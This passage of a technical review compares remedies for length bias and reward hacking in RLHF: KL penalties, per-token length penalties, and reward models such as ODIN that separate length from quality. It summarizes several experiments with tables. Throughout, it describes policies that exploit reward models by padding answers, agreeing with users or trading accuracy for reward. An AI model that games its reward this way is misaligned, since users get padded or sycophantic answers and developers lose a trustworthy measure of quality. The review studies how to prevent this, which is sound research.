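| Pessimistic | On | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | Off | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The penalty raised the win rate by 33 points with the ordinary reward model and lowered it by almost 5 with the pessimistic one. The last policy in the table diverged from its reference more than ten times as much as the first did but performed slightly better, so a large divergence isn't harmful in itself.

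However, the advantage of correcting the reward was small. The best policy with the corrected reward scored 0.6 points higher against human summaries than the best policy with the ordinary reward, though it won more than half of their direct comparisons. The experiment tested only one nonzero value of β against no penalty. The correction targeted overestimation in general, and the experiment did not measure whether the reward model still favored long summaries.

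### When staying close costs accuracy

In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments, the penalty did worst when a rule checked the answers, lowering the 0.5B model's accuracy from 52.1% to 44.2%. A rule that compares an answer with the known solution is much harder to exploit than a learned judge, so there was less hacking to prevent, but the penalty still held the policy close to a model that had started at 3% accuracy.

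In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) constructed a case in which the KL penalty preserves mistakes that training would otherwise remove. A transformer with 101,706 parameters learned 64 single-digit multiplication problems, each with 100 possible answers, so the researchers could compute the probability of every answer exactly. A faulty checker accepted the right answer and one wrong answer to each problem. Before reinforcement learning, the model was right 44% of the time, and about 13% of the answers the checker accepted were wrong.

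Correct and wrong answers that the checker accepts earn the same reward, so the optimal policy π* keeps them in the same proportion as the reference policy at every penalty strength β. Training without a penalty instead reduced the share of accepted answers that were wrong from 13% to 2.5% when the checker's mistake was different for each problem. All the problems share the network's parameters, so training mostly lowers the probability of an answer that the checker accepts on one problem and rejects on 63 others.

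Raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit. The share of accepted answers that were wrong returned to its original level of 13%, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%. At that error rate, accuracy can't exceed about 87% even if the checker accepts everything the model writes. These mistakes therefore explain about two-thirds of the loss, and the rest comes from answers that the checker still rejects.

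The result depends on how many problems the checker gets wrong in the same way. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, training without a penalty no longer reliably suppressed that answer, and training with a larger step size made it far more common. A KL penalty would help there. Length bias and sycophancy probably resemble this case more closely, since a reward model is likely to favor them on many prompts. The loss of accuracy at β = 0.3 is therefore good evidence that tightening the penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that it would do so with these two biases.

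### Smaller KL budgets and reliance on length

Direct measurements of length are scarcer. Apart from the high-KL runs of Singhal and Xu and a KL sweep in the paper on ODIN, a reward model that separates length from quality, the main ones come from Rafailov and colleagues. They asked how well a summary's length predicts how much training has changed its probability. For summaries that each trained policy wrote for new posts, they fitted the equation

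```
ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = γ × length(y) + error
```

and computed R², the share of variation in the left side that length explains. They did this for every model size and for checkpoints throughout DPO training.

Length explained more of the variation in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every model size, it also explained more under smaller KL budgets. Tightening the constraint thus made the policy's changes depend more on length, which is the opposite of what a developer would want.

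The theory of the last section doesn't predict this change in R². According to the formula for π*, the left side of the equation equals r(y)/β − ln Z. For a fixed set of responses to one prompt, changing β scales all the differences between responses by the same factor, so R² should stay the same. The change must come from something else, such as a difference in what DPO learns at each β or in the summaries that each policy writes.

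Rafailov and colleagues hypothesize that a policy with limited capacity, because either the model or the KL budget is small, relies more on simple features of the training data. We can call this the capacity hypothesis. Length is a very simple feature, while accuracy and good coverage of the original post are harder to learn. Under a tight budget, the policy may therefore learn mostly to write longer outputs and improve little in the ways developers want.

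A larger R² between length and the log-ratios doesn't mean longer summaries. Suppose the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 10 under a loose constraint, with length explaining 20% of their variance, and a standard deviation of 2 under a tight one, with length explaining 50%. The part due to length then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. Length accounts for a larger share of the change in the tighter policy's behavior, but it has changed that behavior less. A tighter penalty could therefore reduce length bias and still give a worse tradeoff between length and quality.

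The log-ratio is also a sum over all the tokens in a summary, so some correlation with length could appear even in a policy that has no preference for it. The experiment covers a single task, with training on a fixed set of comparisons. The hypothesis may not hold for PPO and GRPO, which train on newly sampled responses. Rafailov and colleagues did find similar overoptimization with Gemma 2 2B and on a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, so the overoptimization finding depends less on the original setup.

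They also compared ordinary DPO with length-regularized DPO, a variant from Park and colleagues that adds a length correction to the training objective. They tested both on the 2.8B model across a range of KL budgets, which is close to comparing the two remedies. The correction didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. Under small KL budgets, the corrected model had a lower win rate than the ordinary one.

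This seems to be evidence against correcting for length when the KL penalty is already tight, but the corrected model did better once the win rates were adjusted for length. GPT-4 was the judge, and if it favored longer summaries, the unadjusted win rate understated the quality of the corrected model's shorter ones. The shorter summaries could also have been worse, since a longer summary can include more of the original post. These results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

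These experiments include no comparable measurement of sycophancy, but a simple calculation shows why a KL penalty that works against general reward hacking may not prevent it. If the reference policy agrees with the user half the time, a policy that always agrees but is otherwise unchanged has a divergence of only ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. The penalized policy that did well with the ordinary reward in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* was 9.2 nats from its reference. That divergence was small enough to prevent a collapse in quality, but it is more than ten times the divergence required to agree with every user.

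## Length penalties, and how they fared against a stronger KL penalty

Adding a length penalty doesn't require retraining the reward model, so it is an obvious first thing to try. The ODIN paper used one as a baseline. Several formulas are in use, and they differ in how they treat answers that need to be long.

### Forms of length penalty

The simplest version subtracts a constant α for every token:

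```
corrected reward = r(y) − α × length(y)
```

In the formula for π*, the length penalty multiplies the odds of an answer, relative to one n tokens shorter, by exp(−α × n/β). The same α therefore has less effect when the KL penalty is tighter.

A suitable α also depends on the scale of the rewards, which varies between reward models. Singhal and Xu dealt with this by tying the penalty to σ, a moving average of the standard deviation of rewards in a batch:

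```
corrected reward = r(y) + (1 − length(y)/N) × σ
```

They describe N as a length they don't want the policy to exceed, but the penalty per token is the same below and above N. The first σ in the bracket is the same for every answer, so it cancels when answers are compared, leaving a penalty of σ/N per token. An answer that is N tokens longer than another must score one standard deviation higher to tie with it.

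A threshold penalty charges nothing up to some length. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), for example, the charge starts a fixed distance before the maximum length and grows linearly from there. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* divides the reward instead of subtracting from it:

```
corrected reward = r(y) / (1 + α × length(y) / average length)
```

The average is over the batch of answers to the same prompt, and rewards must not be negative.

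Suppose a prompt has three possible answers: a short one of 100 tokens, a padded one of 300 tokens that adds nothing, and a full one of 300 tokens that makes a second point the user needed. Their true quality is 1, 1 and 2, and the reward model adds 0.5 for every 100 tokens.

| Penalty | Short | Padded | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 per 100 tokens | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 per 100 tokens | 0.0 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
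| Threshold: 0.5 per 100 tokens above 200 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Division, α = 1 | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.53 |

A penalty of 0.5 per 100 tokens cancels the bias exactly. The version scaled by σ gives the same differences when σ is 1 and N is 200. Tripling the penalty overcorrects, putting the short answer above the full one. Under the threshold penalty, padding still raises the reward, and a threshold above 300 tokens would not affect any of these answers. Division at α = 1 removes nearly all the reward gained by padding, but it also shrinks the full answer's lead over the padded one from 1 point to 0.44. The full and padded answers both have 300 tokens, so none of these formulas can distinguish them; the reward model has to.

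DPO has no separate reward to subtract from. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, put the penalty into the training formula. They subtract α × length from the reward in the usual objective, write down the optimal policy, and solve for the reward:

```
r(y) = β × ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + α × length(y) + β ln Z
```

Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula removes Z and gives

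```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(D + α × (length(A) − length(B))))
```

where D is β times the difference between the two answers' log-ratios. Training adjusts the policy, and therefore D, to account for the recorded choices. If α is 0.01 and the winning answer is 50 tokens longer, length alone already predicts that choice with 62% probability, so training moves the policy less. If the winner is 50 tokens shorter, length predicts the choice with only 38% probability, and training moves the policy more. Here too a long answer that won on merit gets the same discount as one that won by padding.

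### Why one coefficient doesn't fit every prompt

The reward model's excess reward per token probably varies across prompts, so a constant α would probably not remove the bias on all of them without hurting some answers that need to be long. Suppose the excess is 1 point per 100 tokens on requests for advice and zero on arithmetic. An α of 0.5 points per 100 tokens then leaves half the bias on advice and creates a bias toward short answers on arithmetic.

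Length penalties are now most common in training for mathematical reasoning. A program checks the final answer there, so the reward contains no length bonus to cancel. The penalty only lowers the reward for using more tokens, which hard problems need. *The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that correct answers averaged about 2,342 tokens on easy problems and 7,365 on hard ones. *LEAD* (2026) notes that a tight limit cuts off reasoning on hard problems, while a loose one rarely affects easy problems. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) points out that a short answer is not always an efficient one, because the model may have guessed.

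Varying the length penalty by prompt makes sense in theory, but it doesn't always help in practice. *Apriel-Reasoner* weakens the penalty on problems that the policy seldom solves. *The Halt Vector* tried a separate token limit for each problem, set at the 30th percentile of the lengths of that problem's correct answers. In an analysis of 3,000 problems with eight stored attempts each, a single limit gave no useful training signal on about 52% of problems, while separate limits reduced this to about 1%. But in training, a uniform penalty beat every version with separate limits. Even the uniform penalty shortened answers by only 5.9%, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 80.3%.

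### A length penalty and a higher β in the same experiment

Singhal and Xu made the most direct comparison of the two remedies. They trained Llama-7B policies with PPO on three preference datasets:

- WebGPT has 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to general questions.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions, with upvotes deciding the winner.
- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies, in which a language model wrote the worse reply on instructions to be unhelpful.

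The experiments compared a tighter KL penalty with a length penalty. They raised β from the standard 0.04 to only 0.12, because larger values kept the reward from improving. The length penalty was scaled by σ, with N equal to the fine-tuned model's average length (100, 200 and 50 tokens respectively). The experiments also tested reward scaling, which subtracts the batch's average reward and divides by σ, and omission, which replaces overlong outputs with others from the batch before each update.

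Each cell gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. Twelve simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, judged responses to 500 test prompts per dataset.

| Training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned model) | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| High KL (β = 0.12) | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
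| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Omitting long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

"Failed" means that the reward did not increase during training.

On WebGPT, reward scaling had a win rate of 49%, against 45% for a higher β, at almost the same length. With 500 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the gap could easily be chance. The two policies reached nearly the same learned reward, −0.05 and −0.06. Reward scaling only changes the strength of the KL penalty and doesn't correct for length. Subtracting the average has no effect on π*, and dividing every reward by σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ, which tightens the penalty when σ is above 1.

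The two remaining tests compare a remedy aimed at length with a higher KL penalty (β). On WebGPT, omitting long outputs gave a slightly higher win rate than raising β (48% against 45%), with answers of 127 and 120 tokens respectively. The RLCD result is more informative. Raising β lowered the win rate by 7 points and left answers at 97 tokens, slightly longer than under standard PPO. The length penalty lowered the win rate by about as much but cut answers to 72 tokens, 25 fewer than with the higher β, at the same learned reward of 5.20.

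These failures are evidence against the length penalty. Singhal and Xu tried several variants, including one that applies only above a threshold, and had similar trouble. One likely reason is that the reward model rewarded little besides length, so a penalty large enough to cancel the length bonus left the policy nothing to learn.

They measured this directly. They sorted answers into groups spanning 20 tokens and calculated how much the reward rose within each group, which excludes gains from moving to longer answers. Under standard PPO, the share of the reward gain that remained was 2% on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. (Stack answers were already near the length limit, so there was less room to gain by writing more.)

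On WebGPT, raising the KL coefficient β increased the share of the reward gain unrelated to length to 15%, but mostly by shrinking the total gain. The part unrelated to length rose only from 0.02 to 0.03. On RLCD, the share fell to 19% and the gain unrelated to length fell from 0.25 to 0.12, while answers became no shorter. The RLCD result matches the theoretical case in which the bias is stronger than the benefit, so tightening the KL penalty removes more of the benefit than of the bias.

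### Where the KL penalty helped

The same experiments contain good evidence for keeping some KL penalty. When Singhal and Xu trained policies on length alone, the reward was

```
1 − |length(y)/L − 1|
```

with the target L set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. The win rates here are against the fine-tuned model.

| Policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
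| Length-only reward, with KL penalty | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only reward, no KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
| Longest of 8 samples | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

On RLCD, removing the KL penalty made answers much longer and lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%. Singhal and Xu suggest that repetitive text is an easy way to add tokens but diverges a lot from the reference policy. With the penalty, the policy has to reach the target length by writing something more like a normal detailed answer. A KL penalty can therefore improve the answers a policy learns to give under a bad reward, even though it doesn't correct the reward.

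*AlpacaFarm* (2023), which introduced these simulated annotators, reports that they prefer the longer answer 64% of the time, compared with 62% for humans. Some of standard PPO's lead over policies with shorter answers may therefore reflect length. But length wasn't the only thing that affected the annotators' choices, since picking the longest of eight samples on WebGPT raised the length from 100 to 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. The annotators' length bias matters least where two remedies produced answers of similar length, as on WebGPT. On RLCD it probably worked against the length penalty, whose answers were 25 tokens shorter than those of the high-KL policy.

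### Balancing the preference data

Singhal and Xu got their best result by balancing the comparisons used to train the reward model. Always picking the longer answer agrees with 55.7% of the labels in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. They discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference, then trained new reward models on the remaining pairs.

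On Stack, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.55 to −0.09. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 203 for the fine-tuned model it started from. No other intervention in the study made answers shorter than the starting model's. The policy also won 57% of comparisons with standard PPO, even though the judge tends to favor long answers.

Balancing worked less well on WebGPT and RLCD. On WebGPT, the balanced reward model predicted only 52.6% of held-out choices, barely above chance, and Singhal and Xu give no win rate for a policy trained on it. On RLCD, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and the policy's win rate was 44%. Balancing the totals doesn't remove the length pattern from the pairs that are easiest for the reward model. When Singhal and Xu tracked the reward model's confidence during training, it stayed near zero on most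 pairs, and the confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

### Comparing policies of the same length

Park and colleagues come closer to the ideal comparison, in which both remedies reduce the bias equally. They trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries, using β values of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5 and several values of α. GPT-4 compared 256 answers from each policy with the preferred answers in the data.

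Raising β shortened the answers. But adding a length penalty at a low β produced policies that matched the β = 0.5 policies in length and had win rates higher by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. (The paper gives the low values as 0.05 and 0.01. The second is probably a slip for 0.1, since the paper lists no runs at 0.01.) Because the lengths match, a judge's preference for long answers can't explain the difference in win rates. The penalized policies had also moved further from the reference policy, so they had used the larger KL budget for something other than length. This is what the theory predicts for two policies that show a bias equally often.

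A run at β = 0.1 shows how length bias displaces other learning. Preferred answers in the dialogue data are only slightly longer than rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7), but within the first tenth of an epoch, the model trained with ordinary DPO was writing answers almost twice as long as the fine-tuned model's. Its win rate peaked at that point. With the length penalty, the win rate kept rising for two epochs and ended higher than with ordinary DPO, with answers almost half the length and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

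These results come from one fairly small model and one judge. Rafailov and colleagues later found that the same method lowered unadjusted win rates when the KL budget was small. Still, among experiments that hold length equal, the earlier results are the clearest evidence that penalizing length reduces quality less than raising β does.

### A comparison that favors the KL penalty

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got a different result in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO with either a KL penalty or Singhal and Xu's length penalty. They compared both with their own method, EPPO, which penalizes changes in how much the model's final layer shrinks its internal activations. We can rank the two penalties by how often EPPO beat each one.

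By this measure, the KL penalty did better in 11 of 12 dialogue comparisons, and the length penalty did better in all four summarization comparisons. With Llama3-8B on general instructions, EPPO won 51% and lost 20% against the KL penalty, and won 58% and lost 16% against the length penalty. On summaries, it won 57% and lost 18% against the KL penalty, and won 46% and lost 22% against the length penalty. Two human experts ranked the remedies the same way on both tasks.

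Miao and colleagues make a fair point in favor of the KL penalty: it restrains all exploits, whereas a length penalty can't stop others, such as excessive caution. Their test was somewhat uneven, though, because they chose the best of five KL weights from 0.0001 to 0.5 but used a single N in the length penalty for each task (250 tokens for dialogue and 100 for summaries). They also compared overall quality without matching lengths, so we can't tell from the result which remedy removes length bias with less loss of quality. Their sweep gives little support for tightening the KL penalty further. On general instructions the best weight was 0.01, and policies trained at 0.1 and 0.5 did worse against EPPO.

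A KL penalty can sometimes limit length with almost no loss in quality. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained models to reason before translating, and their responses grew longer without the penalty. Most of the improvement in translation came before that growth, so preventing it with a KL penalty would probably have sacrificed little.

### What length penalties do to accuracy

Training with checked answers gives a cleaner measure of quality, because no judge has to decide which answer is better. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B using GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, a constant penalty of 0.005 per token and a KL weight of 0.04. After 50 steps, the average response on GSM8K fell from 78 to 29 tokens, and accuracy dropped from 53.9% to 35.6%.

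The policy's answers became shorter and less accurate because the change raised its total reward. Cutting 49 tokens reduced the length penalty by 0.245 points, while the lost accuracy lowered the reward by 0.183. The KL penalty was active throughout and didn't prevent the loss of accuracy.

In *Implicit Compression Regularization*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured milder losses in a larger model, Qwen3-8B. They compared a threshold penalty, a group penalty that ranks each answer's length against others in its batch, and their own method, which adds no penalty but gives extra weight to the shortest correct answer in each batch. The first two columns cover seven mathematics benchmarks. AIME 2025 is a difficult high-school competition.

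| Training | Average accuracy | Average tokens | GSM8K | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, no penalty | 70.6% | 5,998 | 96.1% | 52.7% |
| Threshold penalty | 67.6% | 4,311 | 95.5% | 44.7% |
| Group penalty | 64.4% | 3,967 | 94.8% | 40.4% |
| Shortest correct answer | 71.7% | 5,133 | 96.1% | 53.8% |

The threshold penalty lowered scores by half a point on grade-school problems and by 8 points on AIME. Wang and colleagues also tracked the correlation between length and correctness within each batch. It began negative, meaning shorter answers were more often right, and moved toward zero during training. The penalty first removed unnecessary text and then began to remove useful work, but its strength stayed the same.

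A moderate penalty can raise accuracy. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026, *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*) trained three models with several kinds of length control at different strengths, and accuracy often peaked at an intermediate length. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B-Base got 19.5% right with over 12,000 tokens when trained without a penalty, and 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens when trained with a penalty that is weaker on problems the policy rarely solves.

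All these losses and gains concern rewards with no length bias. They show what happens when a penalty is too strong for the task, but not what is lost by canceling a bonus that a reward model wrongly gives for length.

### Penalties in recent preference training

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested length control both with a learned reward and with checked answers. It found that subtracting a length term lowered the task reward at every weight tried, and its equations suggest why. If every answer in a batch has the same task reward, only the length term varies, and its weight cancels when GRPO divides by the batch's standard deviation. A tiny penalty then favors short answers as strongly as a large one. If the policy always gets a problem wrong, training on that problem only teaches it to give shorter wrong answers.

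Dividing the reward avoids this because a reward of zero stays zero at any length. The problem returns when every answer earns the maximum reward, so the method discards those batches.

The division formula worked very well on chat prompts. Ordinary GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark, from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the length of its answers. With the division formula, the score reached 92.8 and the average length barely changed, from 1,171 tokens to 1,178. For the smaller Qwen3-4B, ordinary GRPO lowered the win rate on a benchmark that adjusts for length from 40.1% to 33.9%, while the division formula raised it to 44.1%. These results show that a length correction need not reduce helpfulness, but they don't show how a stronger KL penalty would have compared, because the KL weight β was 0.001 in all the chat runs.

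A length penalty can also change how a policy writes. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that the penalty pushed models toward the shorter of two equivalent grammatical constructions, including some constructions that were not in the training data. A KL penalty made the shift more gradual.

Developers can use both remedies together. Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026), in *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, describe a model that serves more than 200 applications inside one company. For its general chat training, they multiplied the reward by a length factor based on the length of a larger model's answer to the same prompt, and raised the KL weight. The score on a Russian version of Arena-Hard rose from 92.5 to 95.3, while average length fell from 1,332 to 1,261 tokens. They changed both settings at once, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

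## Reward models that separate length from quality

Developers can train the reward model to separate the part of its score due to length from the rest, then remove the length part before training the policy. This replaces a penalty that is the same per token for every answer. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presented a two-headed reward model that most later work builds on or uses for comparison.

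### Two heads and three losses

An ordinary reward model is a language model with a new last layer, or "head", that turns its internal description of an answer into a single score. ODIN has two heads that take the same description as input. One produces a quality reward r_Q and the other a length reward r_L. Training minimizes the sum of three losses.

The ranking loss is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, applied to the sum of the two rewards:

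```
ranking loss = −ln P(preferred answer wins),  with r = r_Q + r_L
```

The sum has to account for the raters' choices, including any taste they have for long answers. This loss doesn't determine how the heads divide the work, since the same sum can come from many different pairs of rewards. The length loss settles that:

```
length loss = |corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)
```

Here corr is the Pearson correlation over a batch of answers. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality reward is uncorrelated with length and the length reward is perfectly correlated with it. If raters chose a padded answer over a concise one with the same content, the sum of the two rewards must favor the padded answer, but the length head can supply the whole difference, so the quality head can score the two equally.

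The orthogonality loss pushes the heads to use different features. Each head is a vector of weights, and the loss is the absolute value of the two vectors' dot product, which is zero when they are perpendicular. A quality head with all-zero weights would minimize both this loss and its part of the length loss without learning anything, so ODIN normalizes the weights to prevent this.

Before training the policy, the developer throws away the length head and uses r_Q alone. The method needs no new preference data and adds no settings to the reinforcement learning stage.

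### What the quality head learned

Chen and colleagues trained their reward models from Vicuna-7B, using 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. For an ordinary reward model, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's τ) was 0.42. For ODIN's quality head, τ was 0.01 and the Pearson correlation was −0.03. Accuracy on held-out comparisons fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%, even though length had been a useful clue, with the longer answer preferred in 66% of those comparisons.

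Accuracy looks less even when we split the comparisons by which answer was longer:

| Reward model | Preferred answer longer | Preferred answer shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% |
| ODIN without the orthogonality loss | 83.3% | 44.8% |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% |

When raters preferred the shorter answer, ODIN still agreed with them less than half the time. These accuracies and the 66% figure imply that ODIN picked the longer answer in about 73% of comparisons, compared with about 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for the raters. So the quality head still favored long answers more than the raters did, even though its correlation with length was near zero.

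One likely reason is that ODIN computes the correlation over batches that mix different prompts. Suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 200 tokens with rewards of 0.5 and 1.5, and another has answers of 300 and 400 tokens with rewards of 0 and 1. The longer answer scores one point higher on both prompts, yet the correlation between length and reward across all four answers is zero. Policy training depends only on reward differences between answers to the same prompt, so this bias would still affect it.

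### ODIN against a tighter KL penalty and a length penalty

Even so, the policies improved. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler algorithm that doesn't need PPO's extra network. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers to 300 prompts with those of the starting model, which averaged 220 tokens. The win score was

```
50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / comparisons
```

so a policy that wins 40%, loses 20% and ties the rest scores 70. Because GPT-4 may favor long answers, they didn't compare single policies. They trained many, varying the KL weight and other settings, and plotted win score against average length. The upper edge of the plot is the best score each method reached at each length. Comparing these edges (they call them Pareto fronts) amounts to comparing remedies at equal length, which is the comparison this question needs.

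Their KL sweep used weights (β) from 0.0025 to 0.02. As the theory predicts, a larger β kept answers from growing too long but also moved the policy back toward its starting point and lowered its win score. The best results came from smaller values of β.

β had almost no effect when the reward was also clipped, meaning that rewards above a ceiling c were set to c and rewards below −c were set to −c. Lengthening an answer can't raise its reward once it reaches the ceiling, so clipping removes some of the incentive for length that a larger β counteracts. The ceiling needs careful tuning, though. With ReMax, a ceiling of 1 was too low and interfered with learning because it hid the differences between good answers and very good ones.

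Subtracting a constant penalty per token raised the front for both algorithms, and ODIN raised it further with the other settings held the same. Chen and colleagues tried several penalty strengths, which gave the length penalty more chances to produce a good result. In the main comparison, runs with the ordinary reward model also had the advantage of clipping, length penalties and a larger computing budget, but ODIN's front was still higher at every length from 210 tokens up.

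The ODIN paper gives an example of the difference in style. Asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, both policies replied that the statement is false and that the sum is 8. The ODIN policy stopped there, after 18 tokens. The policy trained with an ordinary reward and a length penalty went on for 69 tokens, repeating the point and offering further help.

Eight college students also compared ODIN policies with policies trained on the ordinary reward and a length penalty, using 60 prompts for each pair of models. The two policies in each pair had similar average lengths, about 220, 238 or 265 tokens. The students preferred ODIN at all three lengths, and the margin grew with length. They had been told to value brevity, but this can't have helped ODIN much because the lengths were similar. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the ODIN and ordinary policies scored within about a point of each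 other.

This study is one of the better direct tests of the two remedies because it varies the KL weight and corrects the reward in the same setup. Its main weaknesses are that it tests only one small model and relies heavily on GPT-4 as the judge.

### The cost of removing all correlation with length

ODIN aims for zero correlation between the quality reward and length. This target overcorrects if true quality correlates with length, as it may well do. The discussion of length penalties used three answers: short (100 tokens, true quality 1), padded (300 tokens, quality 1) and full (300 tokens, quality 2). The long answers are better on average, so even a perfect reward correlates with length here. Bringing the correlation to zero without changing the short answer's reward or the gap between the long ones would require lowering both long answers' rewards by half a point. The padded answer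 would then score 0.5, below a short answer with the same content, and the full answer's lead over the short one would shrink from 1 point to 0.5.

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, found signs of it when they tested ODIN on WebGPT, a dataset that Singhal and colleagues had used in *A Long Way to Go*. They compared ODIN with balancing the preference data by length and with their own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM). The last column shows how often each policy won and lost against one trained on the ordinary reward, as judged by GPT-4o.

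| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Policy's average length | Won / lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | | 198 | 16% / 50% |
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | −0.07 | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 | 37% / 28% |

ODIN lost more than 4 points of accuracy here, compared with less than 1 in the original experiments. Most of the loss came from comparisons that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive, where its error rate was 45%, against 19% for the ordinary model. Some increase was inevitable because they sorted the comparisons by the lengths of the preferred and rejected answers, and any reward model that stops relying on length will make more mistakes where length happened to predict the right answer.

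Despite its lower accuracy, ODIN compares well with what a KL penalty could have achieved. Raising β far enough returns the starting model, which wrote 198 tokens on average and lost to the ordinary policy 50% to 16%. The ODIN policy was almost as short, at 206 tokens, but lost only 31% to 28%. ODIN therefore removed nearly all the extra length and kept most of the improvement. Bu and colleagues didn't vary β, so we don't know how an intermediate value would have done, but the resulting policy would have had to be very good for its length to match ODIN.

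### Other assumptions about length

ALBM and the other alternatives to ODIN differ mainly in what they assume about how reward depends on length.

| Method | Assumption | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Quality has no straight-line relation to length | Discard the length head |
| ALBM | The right reward for length depends on the prompt | Add the length reward back with a weight for each prompt |
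| Product of experts | A small model reading noisy text learns mostly the length bias | Discard the small model |
| Local regression | The bias is nearly a straight line over a narrow range of lengths | Subtract the line after training |
| Fitted curve | The bias can bend, but has the same shape for every prompt | Remove the reward's correlation with the curve |
| Causal regularization | Rewards should have the same distribution at every length | Penalize differences between length groups |
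| Counterfactual pairs | A rewriter can change an answer's length and nothing else | Train on the pairs, or use them to edit the reward model |

#### A different weight for each prompt

People who ask for something to be explained as if they were five usually want more detail than people who ask what makes garlic taste spicy. ALBM has length and quality heads much like ODIN's, plus a third head that reads only the prompt and outputs a weight w:

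```
reward = r_Q + w(prompt) × r_L
```

On questions from several Reddit forums, ALBM's reliance on length varied by forum roughly as that of human ratings did, while ODIN's stayed low in all of them. ALBM was the only corrected reward model in the table whose policy beat that of the ordinary reward model.

The weakness is that w comes from the same preference data as everything else. The prompt head will learn to reward length for legal advice whether the people asking need long answers or the forum's raters are merely impressed by them. ALBM can therefore correct a length bonus that the reward model applies to the wrong prompts, but it can't correct the raters' own bias toward long answers.

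#### A small model that learns the shortcut

In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) train a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a 560-million-parameter one and multiply their outputs, a technique called a product of experts. The small model has a higher learning rate, and they add random noise to the internal representation of the text it reads. They hope this limits the small model to crude patterns such as length, which the large model then does not need to learn. They do not measure length during training, and they discard the small model before PPO.

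The correction modestly reduced the rank correlation between reward and length, from 0.39 to 0.24 for reward models built on BLOOMZ but only from 0.26 to 0.24 for those built on LLaMA. With Alpaca, a LLaMA model tuned to follow instructions, the policy's answers were 15% shorter than with an ordinary reward, and people preferred them 57% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

The supposedly length-only small model probably also learned something about quality, so discarding it could lose some of that information. In tests with BLOOMZ, it agreed with human choices about as often as the main model (66.7% against 67.5%), while always picking the longer answer would be right only about 58% of the time on a version of the same data.

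A side experiment in the same paper supports the KL penalty. On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with β = 0.05 averaged 51 tokens and won 58% of comparisons with a policy trained without a penalty, which averaged 220. Since 220 tokens is too long for a summary of this kind, the result is good evidence that some KL penalty is better than none, but it doesn't show whether β should be raised above 0.05.

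#### Straight lines and curves

Huang and colleagues' *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) needs no retraining. As Zhao, Cai and colleagues describe it in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), the method fits a straight line to the rewards a model has already given to answers of similar length, then subtracts as bias the part of the reward that the line attributes to length. The slope can differ across lengths, so the overall correction can be nonlinear. However, the method treats the relation between length and reward as the same for every prompt, and in a retest by Fein and colleagues it was less successful at removing length bias among answers to a single prompt.

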